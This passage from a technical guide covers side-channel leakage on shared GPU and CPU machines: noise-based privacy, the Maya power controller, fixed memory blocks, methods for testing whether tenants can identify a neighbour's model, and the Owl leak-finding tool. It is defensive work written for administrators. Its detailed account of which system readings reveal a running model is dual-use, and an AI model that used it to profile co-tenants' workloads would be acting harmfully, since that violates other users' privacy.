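Power or memory traces can differ by any amount, so a later version of the definition, called *d*-privacy, replaces *ε* with *ε* × *d*(*x*, *x*′), where *d* now measures the distance between two traces. Protection is strong for similar traces and weakens as the distance between them grows.

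The guarantee limits what any attacker can achieve, whatever classifier they use. If two models are equally likely beforehand and their traces have *ε* × *d* = *k*, the attacker can choose correctly at most

e^*k* ÷ (1 + e^*k*)

of the time. This is 52.5% for *k* = 0.1, 73.1% for *k* = 1 and 95.3% for *k* = 3.

Averaging still matters, because *k* adds up over readings with independent noise. In the earlier example, Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 20 watts gives *k* = 0.14 for a single reading, which makes that reading almost worthless to an attacker. After 900 readings *k* is 127, and the guarantee no longer limits the attacker in practice. If *k* is calculated by simple addition, keeping it at 1 for all 900 readings requires noise with a standard deviation of about 2,500 watts per reading.

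If the two traces differ only by a constant 2 watts, a single random offset of about 2.8 watts achieves the same *k* = 1, however many readings the attacker takes. Real models also differ in how their power changes over time, so one offset isn't enough. But the example shows why a good design depends on how long the noise lasts as well as how large it is.

#### Applying it to system statistics

Xiao, Reiter and Zhang (2015), in *Mitigating storage side channels using statistical privacy mechanisms*, applied this approach to procfs, the source of the memory and processor totals on Linux. They added noise to the kernel values from which procfs builds its files. Adding noise to each value independently could make free memory larger than total memory, for example, and programs that rely on the values being consistent might crash. The modified kernel therefore adjusts the noisy values to restore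 the expected relationships.

They report that the modified system can mitigate the side channels known at the time while remaining useful for monitoring and diagnosis. Their work predates the attacks that use procfs-style totals against neural networks. A neural network may be harder to hide than a phone app or a keystroke because its memory use changes by hundreds of megabytes, and *d*-privacy gives its weakest guarantee for such large differences.

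Research on network traffic provides evidence that this type of noise can defeat machine-learning attacks. In *Statistical Privacy for Streaming Traffic* (2019), Zhang, Hamm and colleagues used the sizes and timing of encrypted packets to identify which of 40 YouTube videos someone was watching. Their best classifier was right 94.4% of the time. They first altered the traffic to fool that classifier, but an attacker could still identify the videos by switching to another classifier or retraining the same one.

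They then tried two differentially private methods. With suitable settings, both reduced the accuracy of every classifier they tested to 2.5%, the level of guessing, even when the classifier had trained on the noisy traffic. They describe the extra data and delay as moderate. Video players can keep playing through such delays because they store several seconds of video in advance. A tenant who needs an accurate memory figure immediately has no such buffer, so the result doesn't transfer directly.

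Researchers have also begun to apply differential privacy to components smaller than an operating system. *Synthesizing Probabilistic Saturating Counters with Differentially Private Formal Guarantees* (2026) concerns small counters that stop at a maximum value, a type processors use to predict which instructions come next.

### Controlling a processor's power draw

Adding noise to a reported figure does not change how the hardware behaves, so throttling still leaked information after Intel added noise to its energy readings. In 2011, Solar Designer advised making the signal constant or removing it. For power, this means controlling the machine's actual draw.

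*Maya* (Pothukuchi, Pothukuchi and colleagues, 2021) did this with privileged software on three Intel machines. The program measures the processor's power every 20 milliseconds and compares it with a target. To reach the target, it can change the clock speed, force the cores to idle part of the time, or run a "balloon", a program that does pointless arithmetic to use more power.

A constant power target doesn't work well because the controller can react only after the victim's power has changed. Every change therefore still causes a brief peak or dip, which stands out more clearly when the rest of the trace is flat.

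The controller in *Maya* reduces this error by taking past errors into account. At each step *t*, it calculates

action(*t*) = *C* × state(*t*) + *D* × error(*t*),
state(*t* + 1) = *A* × state(*t*) + *B* × error(*t*).

The error is the target minus the measured power, and the state is a list of 11 numbers that summarises earlier errors. *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* are fixed tables of numbers that the researchers derived from tests of how power responded to each adjustment while four training programs were running.

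They also made the target itself change unpredictably. It is a wave plus random noise:

target(*t*) = offset + height × sin(2π*t* ÷ period) + noise.

The software chooses new random values for the offset, height, period and noise every 6 to 120 steps, or about 0.1 to 2.4 seconds. The wave adds regular patterns like those of a program's loops, and the sudden changes look like a program moving from one phase to another.

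#### Why averaging is less effective against it

With ordinary noise, the attacker's recording is the victim's power plus something random, and the average approaches the victim's power. With *Maya*, the recording is

*R*(*t*) = *M*(*t*) + *E*(*t*),

where *M* is the target and *E* is the remaining error. *M* has nothing to do with the victim, so averaging many recordings gives nearly the same result for every program. Only *E* can reveal anything, and it stays small as long as the controller follows the target closely. When Pothukuchi and colleagues averaged 1,000 recordings of each program, the results were almost identical. The recordings did not even show when a program had finished.

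The researchers compared this with a constant target and with random changes to the same three controls. In each case, the attacker trained a classifier on recordings made with the defence running. The first three columns show how often the classifier was right.

| Defence | 11 programs | 4 videos being encoded | 7 web pages | Extra running time | Change in power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 94% | 72% | 51% | 127% | −31% |
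| Constant target | 62% | 90% | 40% | 124% | −11% |
| Changing target | 14% | 24% | 10% | 47% | −29% |
| Guessing | 9% | 25% | 14% | – | – |

The changing target reduced the attacker's accuracy to roughly that of guessing. The 14% for programs is slightly higher, but a classifier trained only on the targets, which were unrelated to the programs, scored 12%. Reading the power up to ten times as often didn't help the attacker.

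The changing target also slowed programs much less than the constant one, because it sometimes allowed them to run at high power. Programs still took 47% longer and drew 29% less power, so they used about 4% more energy in total. A similar slowdown on GPUs would be expensive, because a service that needed 100 GPUs would need 147 to do the same work in the same time.

These strong results apply only to an attacker who reads power. The software changes the clock speed to reach its targets, and the published tests did not give the attacker both power and clock readings. An attacker with both might separate some of the adjustments from the victim's activity, so an administrator should block clock readings as well. The defence also does not hide memory use or cache contention.

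The tests covered CPUs, not GPUs. On a time-sliced GPU, the balloon would have to take turns with the victim, and NVML's power readings may be too slow for a controller designed to respond every 20 milliseconds. A manufacturer could avoid both problems by building the controller into the GPU, and Pothukuchi and colleagues suggest using firmware or hardware to reduce the overhead.

### Making memory use less informative

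Steady memory use is much easier to achieve than steady power, because a program can keep everything inside one fixed block without needing a controller. The block hides changes in memory use but not the load on the processor or GPU.

Software such as vLLM reserves most of a GPU's memory for its key-value cache, but it normally loads the weights first, so an attacker can still observe the loading steps. To hide them, the owner has to reserve the whole block of memory before loading anything.

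The size of the block can also identify the model. Owners can limit this by choosing from a few standard sizes. If the sizes are 10, 20, 40 and 80 gigabytes, an observer learns at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits from the block's size, but needs about 4.3 bits to identify one of 20 equally likely models. The amount of memory wasted depends on the fit, so a model that needs 17 gigabytes wastes 3, while one that needs 21 wastes 19.

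Adding a random amount of memory may waste less, but the amount can't be negative, because the model has to fit. *The Privacy-preserving Padding Problem* (2021) addresses the same constraint in databases by combining extra records with differential privacy. If a model restarts often, the owner should choose the amount once and keep it. If the amount changed at every restart, an attacker could record the total each time, and the smallest total would gradually approach the model's real size.

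### Choosing among the measures

The choice depends largely on how long the secret lasts. The length of one answer is exposed for only a few seconds, so slower updates and moderate noise can protect it well. A model may stay in service for months, which gives an attacker time to average away almost any independent noise.

| Measure | Protection | Cost | Loss to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
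| Own share only | Complete for that reading, if quotas are strict | Capacity that tenants can't lend one another | Little; they can't check how busy the machine is |
| Rounding | Small changes in steady quantities | Very low | Small changes in their own use disappear |
| Slower updates | Short events | Very low | Delayed warnings and less detail for tuning |
| Independent noise | Short workloads that don't repeat | Very low | Unreliable single readings |
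| Noise with a privacy guarantee | A known limit for any classifier, weaker for very different traces | Changes to the kernel or driver | Depends on the chosen *ε* |
| Controlled power | Near guessing in tests on processors | 47% longer running time | Slower work; power readings no longer help with tuning |
| Fixed memory block | Hides loading and growth, but not the size class | Unused memory | Totals no longer show how much memory a program needs |

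For memory, a provider should start by setting strict quotas and showing each tenant figures for its own share, because this protects the neighbours and still helps honest users. For power and temperature, the provider should usually hide the exact readings from tenants and let the operator's software raise alarms for them. A tenant usually needs to know only that the card is hot enough to slow down, not that it is at 83°C. Even this alarm depends on every tenant's workload, so the provider should send it rarely and only after the condition has lasted for some time.

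## Testing whether a configuration leaks

Published attacks show where to look for leaks, but they don't establish whether a particular machine leaks, because its drivers, container settings and GPU generation may all differ from those the researchers used. To test a machine, the administrator records what one tenant can observe while another runs known workloads, then tries to use the recordings to tell the workloads apart. Both tenants should be test accounts on a system the administrator owns.

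### Listing what a tenant can read

The administrator begins by logging in as the least privileged tenant, using the same kind of container or virtual machine and the same startup options that real tenants get. An administrator's account may show more than tenants can see. On a Jetson, for example, tegrastats adds the clock speeds of the GPU and the memory controller when root runs it. If tenants have administrator rights inside their own virtual machines, the test has to include those rights.

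The administrator then lists every figure the account can read, with its scope, update rate and permission. To find the scope, the administrator uses the second account to run the on-and-off workload described earlier for memory and power. If a reading rises and falls with that workload, it covers more than the first tenant's own share.

To find the update rate, the administrator queries the figure very frequently and measures the time between changes. The other tenant's load must vary during the test, because the administrator can't detect a refresh that leaves the figure unchanged. Even infrequent queries can return detailed information. NVIDIA's manual page for nvidia-smi says the tool can report the maximum, minimum and average of a set of samples for power, utilisation and clock speed.

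An error from nvidia-smi does not always mean that the user lacks permission. The tool exits with code 4 if the user lacks permission, code 3 if the GPU does not support the operation and code 12 if it cannot load the NVML library. Code 12 may just mean that the container lacks a file, which a tenant could supply. NVIDIA's *Device Queries* lists an NVML function that reports whether a call is restricted, but it covers permission to change clock settings, not to take readings. The administrator therefore has to try to take each reading.

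The table gives a starting point. "Measure" means the rate depends on the device or driver, and "open" means ordinary users can normally read the figure.

| Reading | Where to look | Widest scope to expect | Update rate | Ordinary users, by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory in use | `/proc/meminfo`, `sysinfo` | Whole machine | Measure | Open |
| Processor load | `/proc/stat` | Whole machine, by core | Measure | Open |
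| GPU memory in use | NVML, CUDA | Whole GPU | Measure | Open |
| GPU use | NVML; `/sys` on a Jetson | Whole GPU | 1/6 second to 1 second in NVML | Open |
| Processor energy | `/sys/class/powercap` | Whole processor | Measure | Blocked on Intel since November 2020 |
| GPU power | NVML | Whole board, even from a MIG partition | Measure | Open |
| Temperature | NVML, `/sys/class/thermal`, `/sys/class/hwmon` | Whole chip or board | Measure | Open |
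| Clock speeds | NVML, `/sys/devices/system/cpu`, `/proc/cpuinfo` | Whole GPU, or each processor core | Measure | Open |
| PCIe traffic | NVML | Whole GPU, including other partitions | Covers the previous 20 milliseconds | Open |
| NVLink traffic | NVML | Every tenant's traffic on the link | Measure | Depends on the driver version |
| GPU performance counters | NVIDIA's profiling tools, CUPTI | Whole GPU | Measure | Administrators only |

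The rate for GPU use comes from a copy of NVML's header file in the source code of Chromium, the open-source browser. Rahman and Tajdari note that most of the GPU figures in the table are available without special configuration on any NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation (2016).

NVML also offers readings outside these rows. NVIDIA's documentation lists separate groups for accounting statistics, virtual GPUs, MIG, and GPM (finer performance figures for newer GPUs). The administrator should try each group from the tenant's account.

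A list of readings cannot reveal leaks through timing. The attack by Song and colleagues read no statistics, so it would have succeeded even on a machine that blocked every reading in the table. The test therefore also needs a few timed operations, such as a fixed calculation on the GPU, a copy over PCIe and a read from main memory. The table of components that MIG and MPS leave shared shows which operations are worth timing.

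### Recording labelled runs

The administrator then decides which secret to test for and labels each recording accordingly, for example with the model family or the number of tokens in the answer. A machine can leak one secret without leaking the other, so each needs its own test.

The candidate models should include the one the owner runs and those most similar to it. A test that compares only a large language model with a small image classifier would probably tell them apart on almost any machine, but it would not show whether an attacker could distinguish two similar language models. The tester should also leave some models out of the attack classifier's training data to see how it performs on unfamiliar variants.

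Each candidate needs the same number of recordings, and the best recording length depends on the machine. Patwari and colleagues used eight seconds on the Jetson Nano, but on the faster Xavier NX accuracy levelled off at 3.5 to 5 seconds, so they used 4.5 seconds. A tester who copies a length from a published study may cut off the useful part of the trace or obscure it with idle time.

The recordings should cover the conditions real tenants will meet, including a model that is loading, one that has been running for an hour, a quiet machine and a busy one. The order of the runs should be random. If the administrator records all the runs of one model in the morning and all those of another in the afternoon, the classifier may tell them apart by a change in room temperature instead of by differences between the models.

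### Comparing a classifier with guessing

The administrator trains a classifier on most of the recordings and tests it on the rest. A random split can put runs made minutes apart in both sets, and such runs share background programs and temperature, which can inflate the accuracy. Holding out whole days for testing shows whether a classifier trained on old recordings still works. If accuracy is high within a day but low on a new day, an attacker needs recent recordings, but one with an account on the machine can make them at any time.

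The result has to beat guessing by more than luck. With *N* equally common candidates, guessing is right *g* = 1 ÷ *N* of the time. Over *n* independent test runs, luck typically changes this by about

*s* = √(*g* × (1 − *g*) ÷ *n*).

For eight families and 640 test runs, *s* is 1.3 percentage points, so any accuracy above about 15% suggests a leak. With only 40 test runs, *s* is 5.2 points, and an accuracy of 20% could easily be luck. A small test can therefore miss a weak leak that an attacker who collects more runs would find.

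This changes the interpretation of the attack's lowest accuracy on the Jetson, 16.9%, measured while another program encrypted 100 megabytes at a time. If the noisy test had as many runs as the quiet one (640), 16.9% exceeds the 12.5% expected from guessing by more than three times *s*. The attack had become nearly useless, but the trace probably still contained some information.

The fair baseline is the score of the best guess that ignores the recording, which is not always 1 ÷ *N*. In the same experiment, accuracy on new variants was 21.4%, which looks better than 16.9%, but always answering "VGG" would have scored 20% because only five of the eight families had new variants, in equal numbers. If the secret is a number, such as the length of an answer, the baseline is always guessing the median.

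### Retraining after turning on the defence

The administrator first runs the whole test without the defence. If the classifier can't identify anything, the test is probably faulty, and the classifier's failure with the defence on would prove nothing. The administrator then turns on the defence, makes new recordings, trains a new classifier on them and tests it on runs also made with the defence on.

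Testing the old classifier on the new recordings without retraining it gives misleading results. Suppose model A uses 300 megabytes and model B uses 400, so a classifier trained on a quiet machine learns to label readings below 350 as A and those above it as B. The defence is a second program that uses no memory half the time and 200 megabytes the other half.

| | Second program uses nothing | Second program uses 200 megabytes |
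|---|---|---|
| Total with model A | 300 | 500 |
| Total with model B | 400 | 600 |

The old classifier misclassifies 500 as model B, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. A retrained classifier learns that 300 and 500 both indicate model A, while 400 and 600 both indicate model B. It is always right, so the second program provides no protection.

Real noise is less tidy than this, but an attacker can adapt to it in the same way. The Jetson accuracies under noise came from a forest trained only on quiet recordings. Patwari and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attacker could add the noise to the training data, or detect and discard disturbed recordings.

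An attacker can also change the classifier or the readings, as the studies of iPhones and YouTube traffic showed. The administrator should try at least two quite different classifiers and every combination of readings the attacker can still access. If the defence adds noise, the test must also give the attacker several recordings of the same workload, since averaging them removes much of the noise.

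### Converting accuracy into bits

Accuracy is hard to compare between tests with different numbers of candidates, because 50% is no better than guessing between two candidates but far better than guessing among a hundred. Converting accuracy into bits makes the comparison easier. Identifying one of *N* equally likely candidates takes log₂ *N* bits, so identifying one of the eight Jetson families takes 3 bits.

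If a classifier has error rate *e*, Fano's inequality gives the least information that the recordings must contain:

leakage ≥ log₂ *N* − *h*(*e*) − *e* × log₂(*N* − 1),

where *h*(*e*) = −*e* × log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) × log₂(1 − *e*).

Together, the two subtracted terms are the most information the attacker could still be missing. The first, *h*(*e*), is the function used earlier to calculate a covert channel's capacity, and it measures the uncertainty about whether the classifier's answer is right. The second covers the fraction *e* of cases in which the answer is wrong, when the attacker needs at most log₂(*N* − 1) more bits to identify the true candidate among the other *N* − 1.

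Accuracy was 86.4% for the Jetson Nano alongside a program that encrypted 10 megabytes at a time, so *e* = 0.136. Then *h*(*e*) = 0.574 and *e* × log₂ 7 = 0.382, which leaves 3 − 0.574 − 0.382 = 2.04 bits. The same calculation converts the other accuracies to bits.

| Block that the second program encrypted | Accuracy | Leakage of at least | Most that the answers could carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 2.89 bits | 2.92 bits |
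| 10 megabytes | 86.4% | 2.04 bits | 2.43 bits |
| 50 megabytes | 42.6% | 0.40 bits | 2.02 bits |
| 100 megabytes | 16.9% | 0.01 bits | 2.34 bits |

The last column uses a formula from *Measuring Information Leakage in Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses* (2017). The paper derives the same minimum as Fano's inequality for equally likely candidates, and a maximum for the same accuracy, log₂ *N* − *h*(*e*). The minimum applies when the classifier's mistakes are spread evenly over all the wrong candidates. The maximum applies when they always fall on the same wrong candidate, because the attacker can then learn to correct them. With two candidates, for instance, an attacker can reverse the output of a classifier that is always wrong and get the right answer every time.

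This is why the last row cannot show that the machine is safe. An accuracy of 16.9% is consistent with almost no leakage, but also with answers that carry 2.34 of the 3 bits. Noise could produce such answers if it made most recordings of one family look like quiet recordings of another. A better classifier might extract more than 2.34 bits from the same recordings.

The administrator can narrow the range by calculating the information from a table of how often the classifier gave each answer for each candidate. With few runs, chance patterns make this estimate too high. To check for this, the administrator can shuffle the true labels at random and recalculate the information, because any that remains is an artefact.

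Researchers have also published general methods for estimating leakage from recorded examples. *F-BLEAU* (2019) treats the system as a black box, and *Information Leakage Detection through Approximate Bayes-optimal Prediction* (2024) estimates how well the best possible predictor would do. Neither is specific to GPUs. Both use only the recorded examples, so they cannot account for a reading that the tester forgot to record.

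### Tests that make a leaky machine look safe

A test on one type of device can overstate or understate leakage on another. Rahman and Tajdari trained classifiers to distinguish training from other work on one model of GPU and tested them on another. Accuracy stayed above 90% when both were data-centre GPUs. Classifiers trained on consumer cards often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs, but accuracy on ordinary workloads reached 100% when the training data included recordings from the target GPU. A tester who trained a classifier on a desktop card and tested it on an A100 might therefore wrongly conclude that the A100 leaks nothing. Each type of machine that tenants will use needs its own test, with recordings from that type.

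A test under one load can also understate the leak. If the test machine is busier than the real one, other programs may hide a signal that tenants could pick up at night, when the real machine is quieter. Testing only known models exaggerates the danger to an owner whose model is unusual. On the Jetson boards, for example, the attack was less accurate on new variants. An owner needs figures for both known models and new variants, since the model may be less unusual than the owner thinks.

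Removing tegrastats from a Jetson had the weakness of addressing a tool instead of the interface beneath it, and a test that relies on nvidia-smi can make the same mistake. According to NVIDIA's manual page, NVML provides much of what nvidia-smi shows and stays compatible between versions, whereas the format of the tool's output may change. A test script that reads that output could therefore stop working after an update and record only blanks. The classifier would then be guessing, which would make the defence look perfect. A script that queries NVML directly avoids this problem, and rerunning the test on a machine known to leak would reveal it.

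The test also needs repeating after every driver update. The list of library changes in NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) takes up 18 pages. An update can also make an old check unreliable, as driver generation R610 did with the flag for performance counters. NVIDIA's *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM* explains how to check the new permissions. An ordinary file listing doesn't name individual users with special access, so the administrator has to look at the full access list of each device file. The same page notes that with Windows driver 425.25, the control panel may not respect the counter setting on some data-centre GPUs. An administrator there would have needed to try reading the counters from an ordinary account, because checking the setting alone would have been misleading.

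Updates to the kernel, the container software or the GPU's firmware can also change what a tenant sees. A full test takes days, so as a reasonable compromise the administrator can repeat just the list of readings and the on-and-off test after every update. They then need to record new runs and retrain only if those results have changed, or if the hardware or workload is new.

### A tool that searches GPU programs for leaks

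Owners can also examine the program they want to protect. *Owl* (Zhao, Xue and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that looks for parts of a CUDA program whose behaviour depends on its input, without needing the source code. The researchers believed it was the first such tool for CUDA programs in general, since existing tools for CPU programs either could not monitor activity inside the GPU or raised many false alarms.

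*Owl* checks whether a program's input affects which kernels it launches and how often, which path the code takes inside a kernel, and which memory addresses it uses. In the published tests, the tool ran each program 100 times with a fixed input and 100 times with random inputs. The fixed-input runs show how much the program's behaviour varies when the input stays the same. If the random-input runs vary in a different way, the input is probably responsible.

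The tool compares the two sets with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible value, the test calculates the share of results in each set at or below that value, then finds the largest difference between the two shares. With 100 independent results in each set, a difference above about 0.19 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. An administrator can use the same test for system-wide readings, by comparing a reading's average in each of 100 runs beside an idle neighbour with its average in each of 100 runs beside a busy one. About one in 20 harmless readings would fail by chance, though, so any failure needs a second test with new recordings.

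Zhao and colleagues tried the tool on an encryption library, on 12 PyTorch functions, and on nvJPEG, NVIDIA's library for compressing images. They checked its reports by hand where they had the source code. The table shows how many of the reported leaks depended on the input.

| Program | Kernel launches | Memory addresses | Paths through the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libgpucrypto (encryption) | None reported | 66 of 69 | 7 of 7 |
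| PyTorch functions | 8 of 8 | 8 of 11 | 6 of 8 |
| nvJPEG | None reported | 45, unchecked | 98, unchecked |

Most of the PyTorch functions tested had no leaks, because they do the same calculations whatever their input. One leak came from a function that formats tensors for display, which launches extra kernels unless every value is zero. Analysing one function took 2.5 to 3.5 hours on a workstation GPU, so testing a large model this way would be slow.

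*Owl* assumes an attacker who can observe every instruction and memory address without noise, so it may report leaks that no real neighbour could detect. It does not examine PCIe traffic, queueing delays or system-wide readings.

A program can be easy to identify even if *Owl* finds no leaks in it. For example, *Owl* will find nothing in an image classifier that does exactly the same work for every picture, but the classifier's memory use as it loads may still reveal that it is a VGG. To protect the model's identity, the owner still needs the test with labelled recordings.
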